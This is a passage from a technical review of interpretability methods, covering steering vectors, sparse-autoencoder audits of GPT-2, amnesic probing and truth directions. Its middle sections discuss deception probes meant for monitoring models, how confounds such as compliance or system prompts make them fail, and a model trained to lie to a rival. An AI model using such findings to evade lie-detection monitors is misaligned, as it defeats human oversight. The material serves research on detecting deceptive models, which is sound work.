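According to Braun, Tan and colleagues (2024) computed difference-in-means steering vectors for two chat models, then added instructions for or against the target behaviour to the test prompts. The vectors had consistently smaller effects on these altered prompts. Even on ordinary test prompts, the vectors shifted the models' behaviour in the wrong direction for many inputs, partly because the models favoured particular answer tokens, such as "A" over "B", although the training data were balanced between them.

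Braun then varied the training prompts. He combined three ingredients (an appended answer, an instruction, and five worked examples) into seven prompt types and computed a vector from 250 pairs of each type. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. Sampling error cannot explain the low values, because redrawing a few hundred pairs of the same type hardly changed the direction. The position where he read the activations probably explains part of the difference. After an appended answer, the model is predicting whatever follows the answer, but without one it is predicting the answer itself.

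Vectors from the seven types steered about equally well on average, which fits the earlier point that very different vectors can have the same effect on one chosen output. None was reliable, since steering moved 29 to 43 percent of test questions the wrong way, depending on the type. Behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were usually easy to steer with the others, but the individual questions that responded often differed. For some pairs of types, the effects were negatively correlated across questions.

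Braun concludes that unreliability comes mainly from how the model represents the behaviour, and that better prompts can't fix it. His results support this for changes in prompt format, but all seven prompt types used the same multiple-choice questions, so the results are weak evidence about new content or open-ended conversation. He also tested every vector on prompts in one format, which may have favoured the vectors made from that format.

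### Instructions against questions

In *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) separated two sources of variation that a single average hides. They studied 20 traits, including humour, hedging and a habit of mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, in three models from the Gemma and Llama families. For each trait, they had a language model write five pairs of opposing instructions and combined each pair with 100 questions, which gave 500 difference vectors per trait at each layer.

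They call their measure of disagreement granularity:

$$G = \frac{\gamma}{A}.$$

Here $A$ is the average cosine between pairs of the 500 differences, and $\gamma$ is the average for pairs that share a question but use different instructions. If $G$ is well above 1, different instructions give similar directions for the trait on the same question, but the direction changes from question to question, so a single average vector blends different directions.

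On Gemma 3 27B, half the traits had a granularity below 1, with "hallucinating" lowest at 0.73. For those traits, two differences from the same question agreed less than two picked at random. This is probably because the wording of the instructions mattered a lot, since random pairs share their instructions about a fifth of the time. A direction with low granularity can therefore still depend on the prompts.

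Robertson and colleagues also found that, on average, the question accounted for 42 percent of the variance in direction, the instructions for 16 percent, and the particular combination of the two for the remaining 42 percent. Each combination occurred only once, so this last figure includes any variation peculiar to a single pair of responses.

Averaging divides the variance from instructions by five, the variance from questions by 100 and the variance from their combinations by 500. That leaves $16/5 = 3.2$ from instructions, $42/100 = 0.42$ from questions and $42/500 = 0.08$ from combinations. If the five instruction pairs are a random sample of possible wordings, instructions cause about 86 percent of the sampling error in the average vector, even though they have the smallest of the three original shares. Doubling the number of questions would barely improve the estimate, but doubling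 the number of instruction pairs would nearly halve the squared error. These estimates still assume that one language model's five paraphrases of one definition are representative of how people might elicit the trait.

A precisely estimated average can still suit few contexts, so it may not steer well. Robertson and colleagues searched over layers and steering strengths and had a language model judge how strongly the output showed the trait and how coherent it was. Across 60 combinations of model and trait, granularity had a correlation of $-0.46$ with the best score they found. Its correlation with the number of trials needed to get within 5 percent of that score was 0.37 by rank and 0.44 by Pearson correlation. These correlations are moderate, and much of the difference between traits has other causes.

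Cleaning up the prompts sometimes helped. For the Golden Gate Bridge trait on Gemma 3 27B, a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest and dominated the average. Scaling all differences to the same length raised the steering score by 6.5 points out of 100. Discarding instructions that disagreed with the majority was less reliable. For "hallucinating", it raised the score by 3.2 points on Gemma 2 2B. On Gemma 3 27B, different instructions disagreed with the majority and removing them lowered the score by 1.3 points, so whether a prompt is good or bad depends on the model.

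### Confounds in larger samples

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues trained false-positive probes on images that an ordinary probe had wrongly flagged as containing a concept. These probes came close to ordinary probes even though the concept was absent from those images. The result probably overstates the role of confounds, because selecting the images this way by itself pulls each false-positive probe towards the ordinary probe that flagged them.

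In a cleaner test, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cut the objects out of the test images and put them on random backgrounds that did not contain the concept. Accuracy fell from 83 to 55 percent for ordinary probes and from 80 to 54 percent for difference-in-means, where guessing would give 50 percent. Some of the drop may be due to the artificial look of the images. But probes trained with outlines of the objects fell only from 63 to 59 percent, which suggests that the ordinary probes relied heavily on backgrounds.

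The researchers also varied the training set from 10 to 250 images per group. Classifier probes kept improving, but difference-in-means did not, because adding images does not remove a correlated background. If a pasture appears in a share $p_1$ of the horse images and a share $p_0$ of the others, the difference in means contains $(p_1 - p_0)$ times the pasture direction, however many images there are. One horse on a beach among 99 in pastures barely changes that term. A classifier can give the exception much more weight, because its training penalizes misclassifying that image. But this requires exceptions in the training set, and more images of the same kind may contain very few.

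### Truth and deception probes on new prompts

Probes for truth and lying are the best-studied case of prompts that fail to generalise, partly because developers hope to monitor models with these probes. Most researchers score them by AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a score near 0 means the probe ranks the examples almost perfectly in reverse.

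*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the standard training data as instruction pairs, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compares 2,000 probes that differed in their instructions, the facts used, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variance in performance, while the layer explained 2.7 percent and the facts 2.5 percent.

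Testing a probe on new facts is a weak test if the instructions in the prompt stay the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.0, and the same held for every other combination of the three subjects. But all the lies came from one prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template.

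*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of cases on Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on one of five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional or ethical) worked well on the other four, but scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying that reverse a usual association. In one, the model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user has asked the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement goes against the request. A probe trained on all these cases together did well on each of them. The failures therefore came from the choice of training prompts, since a direction that covers all the cases does exist.

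Ying and colleagues could predict these successes and failures almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.98$) from a modified cosine similarity between probes:

$$\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the test activations. Ordinary cosine similarity predicted them much less well ($R^2 = 0.56$). The result is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is simply the correlation between the two probes' readings on the test data. If probe B, trained on that kind of data, is nearly perfect there, then a probe whose readings correlate with B's must do well too. The comparison still shows that an ordinary cosine between two probes can be a poor guide to whether they detect the same thing. Activations in this experiment varied along fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192, and differences between probes in the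 remaining dimensions hardly affect their readings.

### What the probes had learned

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) investigated which associations were responsible by collecting false statements from models playing characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They first compared these with true answers the models gave as ordinary assistants. A probe can pass this test by recognising the character's system prompt, so they then placed both answers after the same character prompt and scored the probes again.

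They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that usually accompanies it. In the likelihood test, earlier examples make the false answer more probable. In the belief test, the model's character privately believes the false answer. In the compliance test, the model must put its answer in square brackets, but the options are a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. The table gives AUROCs on Llama 3.3 70B for four earlier kinds of probe and their own.

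| Training data for the probe | Different system prompts | Same system prompt | Likelihood | Belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies in the same context | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
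| von Klinski and colleagues' probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe in the fourth row was trained on by far the most data, almost 130,000 responses. Because each true reply shared its context with a false one, the probe couldn't rely on the system prompt, and its score barely changed when both answers followed the same prompt. But the true replies repeated information from the system prompt and the false ones contradicted it, so truth was still correlated with compliance. The probe failed the compliance test by a wider margin than any other in the table.

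von Klinski and colleagues started from the recipe in the first row. They added questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer, so that the true answer was now the disobedient and improbable one, and they also added a third subject, chemical symbols. The compliance score rose from 0.11 to 1.00. They had designed the training data with these tests in mind, so the perfect scores are unsurprising. The improvement on the character prompts, from 0.89 to 0.98, is better evidence, because the training data contained no such characters.

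*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) uses a simple case in which the system prompt states a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. On ally prompts, the true value and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained only on those prompts could be tracking either, and it is impossible to tell which from the labels.

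Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always lied to the rival. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally prompts had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value on rival prompts. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there, although the first score alone might suggest that the model had stopped representing the truth. The mixed set was about twice as large, and the experiment did not compare sets of equal size, so it does not isolate the effect of including prompts where the true value and the model's answer differ. However, more ally prompts would not have separated the two, because they are identical on those prompts. The true value also appears in the prompt, and the successful probe may simply read a retained copy of it.

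A second experiment shows that ordinary validation can miss a large difference between probes. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different system prompts and compared a probe refitted for each system prompt with one fitted once and then frozen. For one system prompt, both probes classified unseen ally prompts perfectly, but on the rival prompts the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

### What negative examples must hold fixed

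Good negative examples match the positive ones, on average, in everything except the concept. For a truth probe, the two sets should match in system prompt, question, answer format and length, how probable the answer is, and whether the answer follows the instructions.

Pairing sentences that differ only in the concept is the most direct way to keep other differences between prompts from affecting the direction. It also reduces sampling error, since any noise that the two sentences share cancels.

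Some properties can't be separated from compliance this way. For example, if the instruction is to answer truthfully, no false answer can comply with it. The researcher then also needs prompts for which false answers comply and true ones don't, and how many depends on the estimator. Difference-in-means needs equal numbers of both kinds. In von Klinski and colleagues' training data, a third of the examples reversed the link between truth and compliance and two-thirds kept it, so a difference in means would keep about a third of the original compliance component. They used logistic regression, which can remove the remainder because a direction that relies on compliance misclassifies the reversed examples.

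The negative examples also help to define the concept. If the positive examples come from an astronomy textbook and the negatives all come from a geology textbook, this controls for textbook style, but the resulting direction is astronomy minus geology. Steering along it could make the model talk less about rocks, and a sentence about the geology of Mars might score near zero. It would be better to use negatives in the same style from many subjects.

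Researchers can never know that they have matched every relevant property. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe based on "Did you lie?" was nearly perfect on the likelihood, belief and compliance tests, but it scored 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character prompt. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably more confounds to find.

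## Audits of real dictionaries with prompt sets in place of the truth

The truth probes failed on new kinds of prompt even after training on thousands of examples. Bal's audit of GPT-2 small uses sixteen prompts per concept. Bal derives the concept direction from these prompts, uses it to pick a latent from the dictionary, and then tests on the same prompts whether the latent fires and what removing it changes.

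### Eighty-three concepts, seven matches

Joseph Bloom released the dictionary, which has 24,576 latents, in 2024 for the input to layer 8 of GPT-2 small. According to its model card, *GPT2 Small SAEs*, it was trained on 300 million tokens of web text, with a penalty on the total size of the latents and separate encoder and decoder weights. It has no TopK step, so a latent can fire regardless of how strongly the others fire.

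Bal wrote prompts by hand for 83 concepts from geography, the natural sciences, sports and skilled trades such as beekeeping and glassblowing. Each concept had eight sentences that contained it and eight that did not. Bal took the activations at the last token, computed the difference in means, and matched it to a latent by absolute cosine, as in the toy models. Because a direction estimated from prompts is a weaker reference than a known one, Bal lowered the cosine threshold for a match from 0.90 to 0.50. Even 0.50 may be strict, since under the simple assumptions used earlier an eight-prompt estimate has a cosine of only about 0.59 with the true direction.

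For the causal tests, Bal put the autoencoder's reconstruction back into the residual stream, ran the remaining layers, and averaged the logits of a few words typical of the concept. To measure specificity, Bal compared the change in this average with the changes in the averages for the other audited concepts' words.

Seven of the 83 concepts met the threshold. For one of the seven, the matched latent never fired on the concept's sentences. Bal reports this as an inert rate of 14 percent, "qualitatively consistent" with the toy models. That agreement is weak evidence, because an exact 95 percent confidence interval for one in seven runs from 0.4 to 58 percent.

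The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 5.34, and the median steering specificity was 2.23, with an interval from 0.69 to 3.54. At a specificity of 1, an intervention moves the concept's own words no more than it moves another concept's words on average. Both intervals include 1, so the audit doesn't establish that these latents affect their own concepts more than the rest. Bal recommends reporting such audits at several cosine bars and several layers, but this one used only one of each.

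The 76 concepts that did not meet the threshold are weak evidence about the dictionary, because it may contain no latent for a given concept, or the estimated direction may have been too poor to find the right one.

### Latents that match unrelated concepts

Latent 14149 was the nearest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Its cosines with them ranged from 0.30 to 0.70 in absolute value, with mixed signs. The largest is well above the threshold, so at least one of the seven "recovered" concepts shares its latent with seven other concepts. Latents 4504 and 17413 were each nearest to five concepts and latent 17241 to four, so these four latents account for 22 of the 83 matches.

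Bal interprets the collisions as evidence that the dictionary has too few separate directions. The paper leaves two other explanations open: the collisions may be an artefact of the estimated directions, or the latent may really represent many concepts. Errors spread evenly over all directions could not produce the collisions. If the decoder vectors were also spread evenly, the closest of the 24,576 would have an absolute cosine of only about 0.15 with a random direction, and a different latent would be closest each time.

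However, errors concentrated in a few directions could produce them. Suppose a concept shifts activations by $D$, and activations vary along one direction with a standard deviation of $2D$. The difference between two eight-prompt averages then has a random component along that direction with a standard deviation of $2D\sqrt{2/8} = D$, as large as the concept's shift. This component is equally likely to be positive or negative. Many concepts would therefore match a latent lying along that direction, some positively and some negatively, as they do with latent 14149.

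Sun and colleagues found candidates for such a latent in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. Some frequently active latents in these dictionaries lie almost completely within the first principal components of the activations, and others track a token's part of speech or position in the text. A quick check on latent 14149 would be to measure how often it fires on ordinary text.

The prompts can also create collisions. In an intermediate batch of 73 concepts, Bal included countries and used the same eight sentences for each, changing only the names. Collisions became more common and fewer concepts cleared the bar. The shared template explains both results if the negative prompts don't use it. Each country's estimated direction is then $t + u_c$, where $t$ comes from the template and $u_c$ from the country. If $t$ is twice as long as $u_c$ and all these vectors are perpendicular, the estimated directions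 for any two countries have a cosine of 0.8. A latent lying exactly along one country's $u_c$ would have a cosine of 0.45 with that country's estimated direction and miss the bar.

In the introduction, Bal writes that a "controlled negative case", apparently the templated batch, rules out templates as the cause of the recurring latents. The audit does show that the latents can recur without templates, because they also recurred in three other batches, of 33, 48 and 83 concepts. But one person wrote all the prompts, and Bal measured activations only at the last token of each, so the batches could still share a less obvious bias.

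### What the causal tests take from the estimate

Bal concedes that the estimated direction and the small prompt sets weaken the correlational side of the audit, but adds that the causal side "does not depend on the direction estimate". This is true of the arithmetic. Once a researcher has fixed latent $j$, she can check whether it fires by running the encoder, and she can ablate it with $h \mapsto h - z_j d_j$. Neither step contains a concept direction. But the audit reaches latent $j$ through the estimate $\hat\delta$:

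$$j = \arg\max_k \left|\cos(\hat\delta, d_k)\right|, \qquad s = \mathrm{sign}\big(\hat\delta^\top d_j\big),$$

where $s$ is the sign that steering needs. The estimate also decides which concepts clear the bar and so enter the reported medians. The table lists what each step uses.

| Step | Estimated direction | Prompts | Chosen words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the latent and sign | Directly | Yes | No |
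| Applying the cosine bar | Directly | Yes | No |
| Fired fraction | Through the choice of latent | Yes | No |
| Ablation specificity | Through the choice of latent | Yes | Yes |
| Steering specificity | Through the choice of latent and sign | Yes | Yes |

An error in the direction therefore produces a clean causal result for the wrong latent, possibly a close neighbour of the right one, rather than a blurred result for the right latent. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that decoder vectors in a published GPT-2 dictionary form clusters. Clusters of more than three latents typically had about twice as many latents as dimensions needed to capture most of the cluster's variance. Each latent has its own firing condition, so the nearest match to $\hat\delta$ could be inactive on a sentence where its neighbour fires.

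With only eight sentences, it is easy to call a latent inert by mistake. A latent that fires on 30 percent of texts about the concept has a 6 percent chance of firing on none of the eight, and zero out of eight is compatible with a true rate of up to 31 percent at 95 percent confidence. With the 500 inputs of the toy experiments, the corresponding limit was 0.6 percent. Bal's procedure also counts a latent as silent if it fires on "telescope" in mid-sentence but not at the last token.

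Reusing the prompts has the opposite effect. Suppose latent $j$ fires with strength $z$ on three of the eight astronomy sentences because they mention a university, and on none of the others. It adds $\tfrac{3}{8} z\, d_j$ to the difference in means, which makes it more likely to be chosen as the match, and it then has a fired fraction of 3/8 on the same sentences used to select it. Testing it on new astronomy sentences would reveal the mistake.

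The chosen words determine what counts as an effect. If the list for astronomy contains "orbit" and "telescope", a latent that promotes "galaxy" and "nebula" can look ineffective. Using raw logits can also distort the results. Raising every logit by the same amount leaves all probabilities unchanged, but unless the software subtracts the average logit, the shift counts as an equal effect on every concept and pulls the specificity towards 1 or −1.

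### How narrow prompts mislead

A latent with a high interpretability score can still fail to fire on many relevant passages. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model passages that activate a latent, asked it to write similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages activated the latent. They used a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Poorly written passages don't explain these failures, because human raters found 79 percent of the passages that failed to activate a latent indistinguishable from its real examples, and they gave the same rating to 83 percent of actual examples. But Tian and colleagues had filtered out about four-fifths of the latents they sampled, so these results may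 not hold for the whole dictionary.

A paraphrase can turn a latent off. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2. Rarely active latents stayed on after a paraphrase 65 percent of the time in a small dictionary and 59 percent in a larger one that also allowed more active latents. Latents that had barely passed the TopK cutoff were the most likely to turn off. Bloom's dictionary has no such cutoff, so its rates may differ. Even at 59 percent, a latent would almost never stay off for all of eight independent paraphrases. A good latent will therefore usually look inert only if the prompts all share the same gap.

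Suppose our researcher takes her eight astronomy sentences from a textbook chapter on spacecraft and her eight other sentences from chats about cooking. One latent in the dictionary fires on all astronomy sentences except those about spacecraft, which have their own latent. Another fires on textbook prose on any topic. She later builds a broad set in which a quarter of the astronomy sentences are about spacecraft. Half of the astronomy sentences and half of the other sentences in this set come from textbooks, and the rest come from chats.

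| Latent | Narrow set: astronomy | Narrow set: other | Broad set: astronomy | Broad set: other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astronomy except spacecraft | 0% | 0% | 75% | 0% |
| Textbook prose | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

On the narrow set, the astronomy latent looks inert and the textbook latent looks perfect. The textbook latent may also pass the ablation test. If it promotes technical nouns, removing it lowers "orbit" and "telescope" more than "oven" and "honey", which gives a specificity above 1. Comparing astronomy words with chemistry and geology words would reveal that the latent isn't specific to astronomy.

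In a real dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found one latent that fires on words starting with a lowercase "l" and another that fires on words starting with a capital "L". A set of prompts without capitals would make the second latent look inert for the concept "starts with L", even though it detects the capitalized words.

### Choosing candidates without a direction

The simplest way to avoid the estimated direction is to compare the labels with the latents' activity. Our researcher could rank all latents by how much more often they fire on astronomy sentences than on the others. This ranking uses the encoder, so a latent that never fires on the prompts can't come out on top. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies the idea to labelled images. To allow for concepts that the dictionary has split across several latents, it uses a greedy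 search to find a small group whose combined activity reproduces the labels, then tests the group on images that differ in exactly one concept.

If the aim is to change the model's behaviour, she can rank latents by their estimated effect instead. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, did this at OpenAI with a model that had generalised from training on inaccurate health information to broader misbehaviour. They collected 35 pairs of completions, with one misaligned and one acceptable completion of the same prompt in each pair. For each completion and each latent they computed

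$$-\,(g^\top d_j)\,\big((a - \bar a)^\top d_j\big),$$

averaged over the tokens of the prompt. Here $a$ is the activation, $\bar a$ its average over many prompts, and $g$ the gradient of the completion's loss. The expression estimates how much less probable the completion would become if the component of $a$ along $d_j$ took its average value. They ranked latents by the difference between the misaligned and the acceptable completions.

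The top 100 latents by attribution included more that could steer a model towards or away from misalignment than did 100 latents chosen by how much their activity differed between the misaligned model and an aligned one. The comparison changes both the measure and what is compared, since the attribution ranking contrasts completions and the activity ranking contrasts models. The result still agrees with Guo and colleagues' finding that attribution is good at locating latents with an effect.

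The formula leaves out the encoder, so a latent can rank highly without ever firing, and anyone who wants to use it for monitoring has to check separately whether it fires. The ranking also doesn't show what a latent means. The top latent also ranked first for a second behaviour, endorsing a user's beliefs when the model should not. It fired most strongly on heated political argument, and steering with it produced incendiary text, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing called it the "provocative" feature.

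Both ways of choosing candidates still depend on the examples. On the narrow prompt set above, ranking by activity would put the textbook latent ahead of the astronomy latent.

### Trouble with "the keys"

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, ran into this problem with the dictionary that Bal audited. They tested GPT-2 small on 300 prompts such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". The model got 239 right and 61 wrong. They averaged each latent's activation over the last three tokens and ranked all 24,576 latents by how strongly that average differed between failures and successes, without estimating a direction.

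Latent 17,491 came first, with an average activation of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label concerns encryption and security keys. In 45 of the sentences the object handed over was "the keys", and the latent was essentially inactive on the rest. The model failed on 42 of those 45 sentences (93 percent) but on only 19 of the other 255. The latent was active on 42 failures and three successes, the same counts as among the keys sentences. So it detects keys, but it doesn't distinguish the keys sentences the model gets wrong from those it gets right.

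Moghadasi and Ghaderi considered whether the model fails on the keys sentences because it confuses house keys with cryptographic ones and loses track of the people, as the latent's label suggests. When they ablated the latent at every token, accuracy on these sentences went from three in 45 to two in 45, so removing it didn't repair the failures.

They then generated the sentences again with different random seeds. Over five runs, including the original, the model failed on 75 to 93 percent of the keys sentences, but latent 17,491 ranked first in only one run. Latent 7,536 ranked first in two, and latents 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. These changes in rank are minor, because all four latents were nearly tied in the first run, with standardised differences between 2.78 and 2.93. All four probably respond to the keys sentences. If so, ablating one leaves the others in place, and the result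 rules out only the simplest causal account. Ablating the whole group would better test whether the model's errors depend on these latents.

The scoring further weakens the negative result. A trial counted as a success only if the first word of the continuation was the right name. If an ablation raised the probability of "Mary" from 5 to 30 percent while another word stayed at 40, accuracy would not change. The scoring may also explain some of the failures, because "The keys to" is often followed by "the car" or "the house", and a model that continues this way fails the test without confusing the two people. The difference between the log-probabilities of the two names would be more sensitive and would distinguish these continuations from confusion between the two people.

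The choice of token matters here too. Moghadasi and Ghaderi read the last three tokens, which include "keys" in a sentence that ends "gave the keys to". If they had read only the last token, as Bal did, they might have missed the latent.

### Three tests on separate data

A protocol from particle physics addresses several of these weaknesses. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model*, Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues (2026) studied PolarBERT, a transformer that estimates a neutrino's direction from pulses of light in the IceCube detector in Antarctica. The model summarises each event in 256 numbers, and a small network called a head uses them to estimate the neutrino's direction. The team's main dictionary has 1,024 latents. As in a language model, a concept's true direction in the 256-dimensional summary space is unknown, but the team can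 define concepts by measured quantities. For example, they call an event "clean" if few of its pulses were incompletely recorded, since such pulses are more prone to noise.

They divided a million simulated events into five sets that share no events. The dictionary learns from 75 percent of them, and 10 percent serve to check its reconstructions. The remaining sets, with roughly 70,000, 60,000 and 20,000 events, serve for finding candidates, confirming them and intervening on them. A latent then has to pass three tests in order:

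1. **Association.** Its activation must separate events with and without the concept, with an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the discovery set. They score the chosen latent again on the confirmation set without adjusting anything.
2. **Selectivity.** It must still separate the two groups after matching on pulse count, total light, the number of fully recorded pulses and the particle's true direction.
3. **Causal relevance.** Removing it must change a given head's output by more than a fixed minimum and by clearly more than removing 20 other latents that fire about as often.

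Latent 640, the best candidate for clean events, had an AUROC of 0.913 in discovery and 0.911 in confirmation, where its lowest score after matching was 0.787. Latent 946 shows why the second test is useful. Among the 1 percent of events that activated it most, clean events were 15.2 times as common as in the whole sample, compared with 15.4 times for latent 640. A researcher who labelled latents by their strongest examples, the usual practice with language models, could have given both the same name. But latent 946 fired on only 1.4 percent of events, and its AUROC was 0.60 overall and fell to 0.51, close to chance, after matching.

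For the latent that detects noisy events, Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues could not match on the number of fully recorded pulses, because that number almost determines which group an event belongs to. They also kept one latent as a "secondary" finding, although its AUROC of 0.698 was below their own threshold. When they trained four dictionaries from different random seeds, a clean-event latent passed all the matching tests in three, but the noisy-event latent passed only in the original.

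The causal test gave opposite results for different outputs. Removing latent 640 changed the average error of the predicted direction by 0.034 degrees, about the same as removing unrelated latents, whereas replacing the whole summary with its average moved the prediction by 56 degrees. A second head, trained on the same summaries, predicted how large the direction error would be. Removing latent 640 raised that prediction by about 36 percent (calculated on the predicted error plus one degree), far more than the control removals did. The same pattern held in all four dictionaries. Calling a latent "causally inert" is therefore incomplete without naming the output. In Bal's audit the output is the chosen words, and a latent that doesn't affect them may still affect grammar, style or a later sentence.

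A latent can also affect an output without representing the proposed concept. Latent 973 became more active on average as events got brighter, but its activation barely separated bright events from dim ones, and it failed the selectivity test. Removing it increased the direction error by 11 to 15 degrees, and so did moving it either way from its normal value. A researcher who ran the intervention first might have called it a brightness feature.

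Applying the protocol to astronomy in GPT-2 would take far more than sixteen sentences, since each stage needs its own set, and matching sentences on style or subject is harder than matching events on a pulse count. Separate sets also don't remove a bias they all share. All five sets of neutrino events came from one simulated sample, so the splits would not expose a correlation peculiar to that sample. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues partly guarded against this by injecting artificial noise-prone pulses into the events, which made the noisy-event latent more active and latent 640 less active. The equivalent for text is a pair of sentences that differ only in the concept.

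## Detecting, steering and removing with the same direction

A researcher who has estimated a unit-length concept direction $v$ can detect the concept in an activation $h$ by computing $v^\top h$, steer by adding $\varepsilon v$ to $h$, or remove the direction from $h$, all without needing a matching dictionary latent. Successful detection shows that the activations contain information about the concept. Successful steering shows that moving the activations along $v$ is enough to change the model's behaviour. Removal tests whether the model relied on the direction before any intervention.

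Detection reads $v^\top h$, the component of the activation $h$ along the unit direction $v$. If $g$ is the gradient of the output, then to first order steering changes the output by $\varepsilon\, g^\top v$ and removal changes it by $-(v^\top h)(g^\top v)$. Removal therefore has a large effect only if the model responds to the direction and the reading is large. The researcher chooses the steering strength $\varepsilon$, but the activation determines how much removal subtracts. If astronomy sentences have an average reading of 2, removal subtracts 2 units on average, but she can steer with 20. With a large enough $\varepsilon$, a direction that the model hardly uses can pass the steering test and fail the removal test.

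### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used removal to check probing results in BERT. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from final-layer activations, projected out the directions it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. They repeated this until a new classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label. They then had BERT predict words from the edited activations.

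Any large edit can damage a model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed an equal number of random directions. As a second control, they gave the labels back and retrained the output stage to test whether the damage came from the missing property. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy started high.

| | Part of speech | Named entities | Phrase starts | Phrase ends |
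|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions removed | 264 | 133 | 36 | 22 |
| Accuracy of always guessing the most common label | 31.8% | 86.1% | 59.3% | 58.5% |
| Probe accuracy | 92.3% | 93.5% | 85.1% | 83.1% |
| Word prediction, unedited | 94.1% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Word prediction, random directions removed | 89.7% | 92.6% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| Word prediction, property removed | 61.9% | 83.1% | 94.2% | 94.3% |

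A probe could detect phrase boundaries well, but removing them did no harm when BERT could see the word. When the word was hidden and BERT had to infer it from context, removal lowered accuracy by 0.8 points for phrase starts and 1.5 points for phrase ends, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for random directions. Across the study's six properties, probe accuracy had a rank correlation of only 0.085 with the damage from removal, though six properties are too few to rule out a real relationship.

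The method can remove too much. To erase 41 types of grammatical dependency, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions. Accuracy fell to 7 percent, but it also fell to 12 percent when they removed random directions instead.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones. For dependencies, however, the control removed 779 random directions, enough to span all 768 dimensions, so it must have erased everything.

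They then tried a smaller edit, which removes only the difference between each class's mean and the mean of the rest. This makes all the class means equal, so by the LEACE theorem a linear classifier can't use the edited representation to predict the class. For part of speech, the edit removed 12 directions instead of 240. Word prediction accuracy fell from 94.1 to 86.9 percent, while removing 12 random directions left it at 94.1. LEACE lowered it to 90.2 percent, and the original method lowered it to 73.0. BERT does seem to use part of speech, but most of the damage from the original method probably came from removing other information. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* argues more generally that removal guided by a probe can leave some of the concept in place and, at worst, destroy everything the task needs.

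### Truth directions of similar accuracy

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, compared estimators of the truth direction by steering with the directions they produced. They trained probes on LLaMA-2 activations at the end of simple true and false statements, such as "The city of [city] is in [country]". They then showed the model two labelled examples and a new statement about the meaning of a Spanish word. They added the truth direction if the new statement was false, subtracted it if the statement was true, and measured the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

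The score is the share of the original gap between true and false statements that the intervention closes. A score of 0 means the intervention has no effect. A score of 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or labels true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones. The table averages the scores for adding and subtracting the direction.

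| Training statements | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, difference-in-means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.16 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Probable and improbable text | 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.48 |

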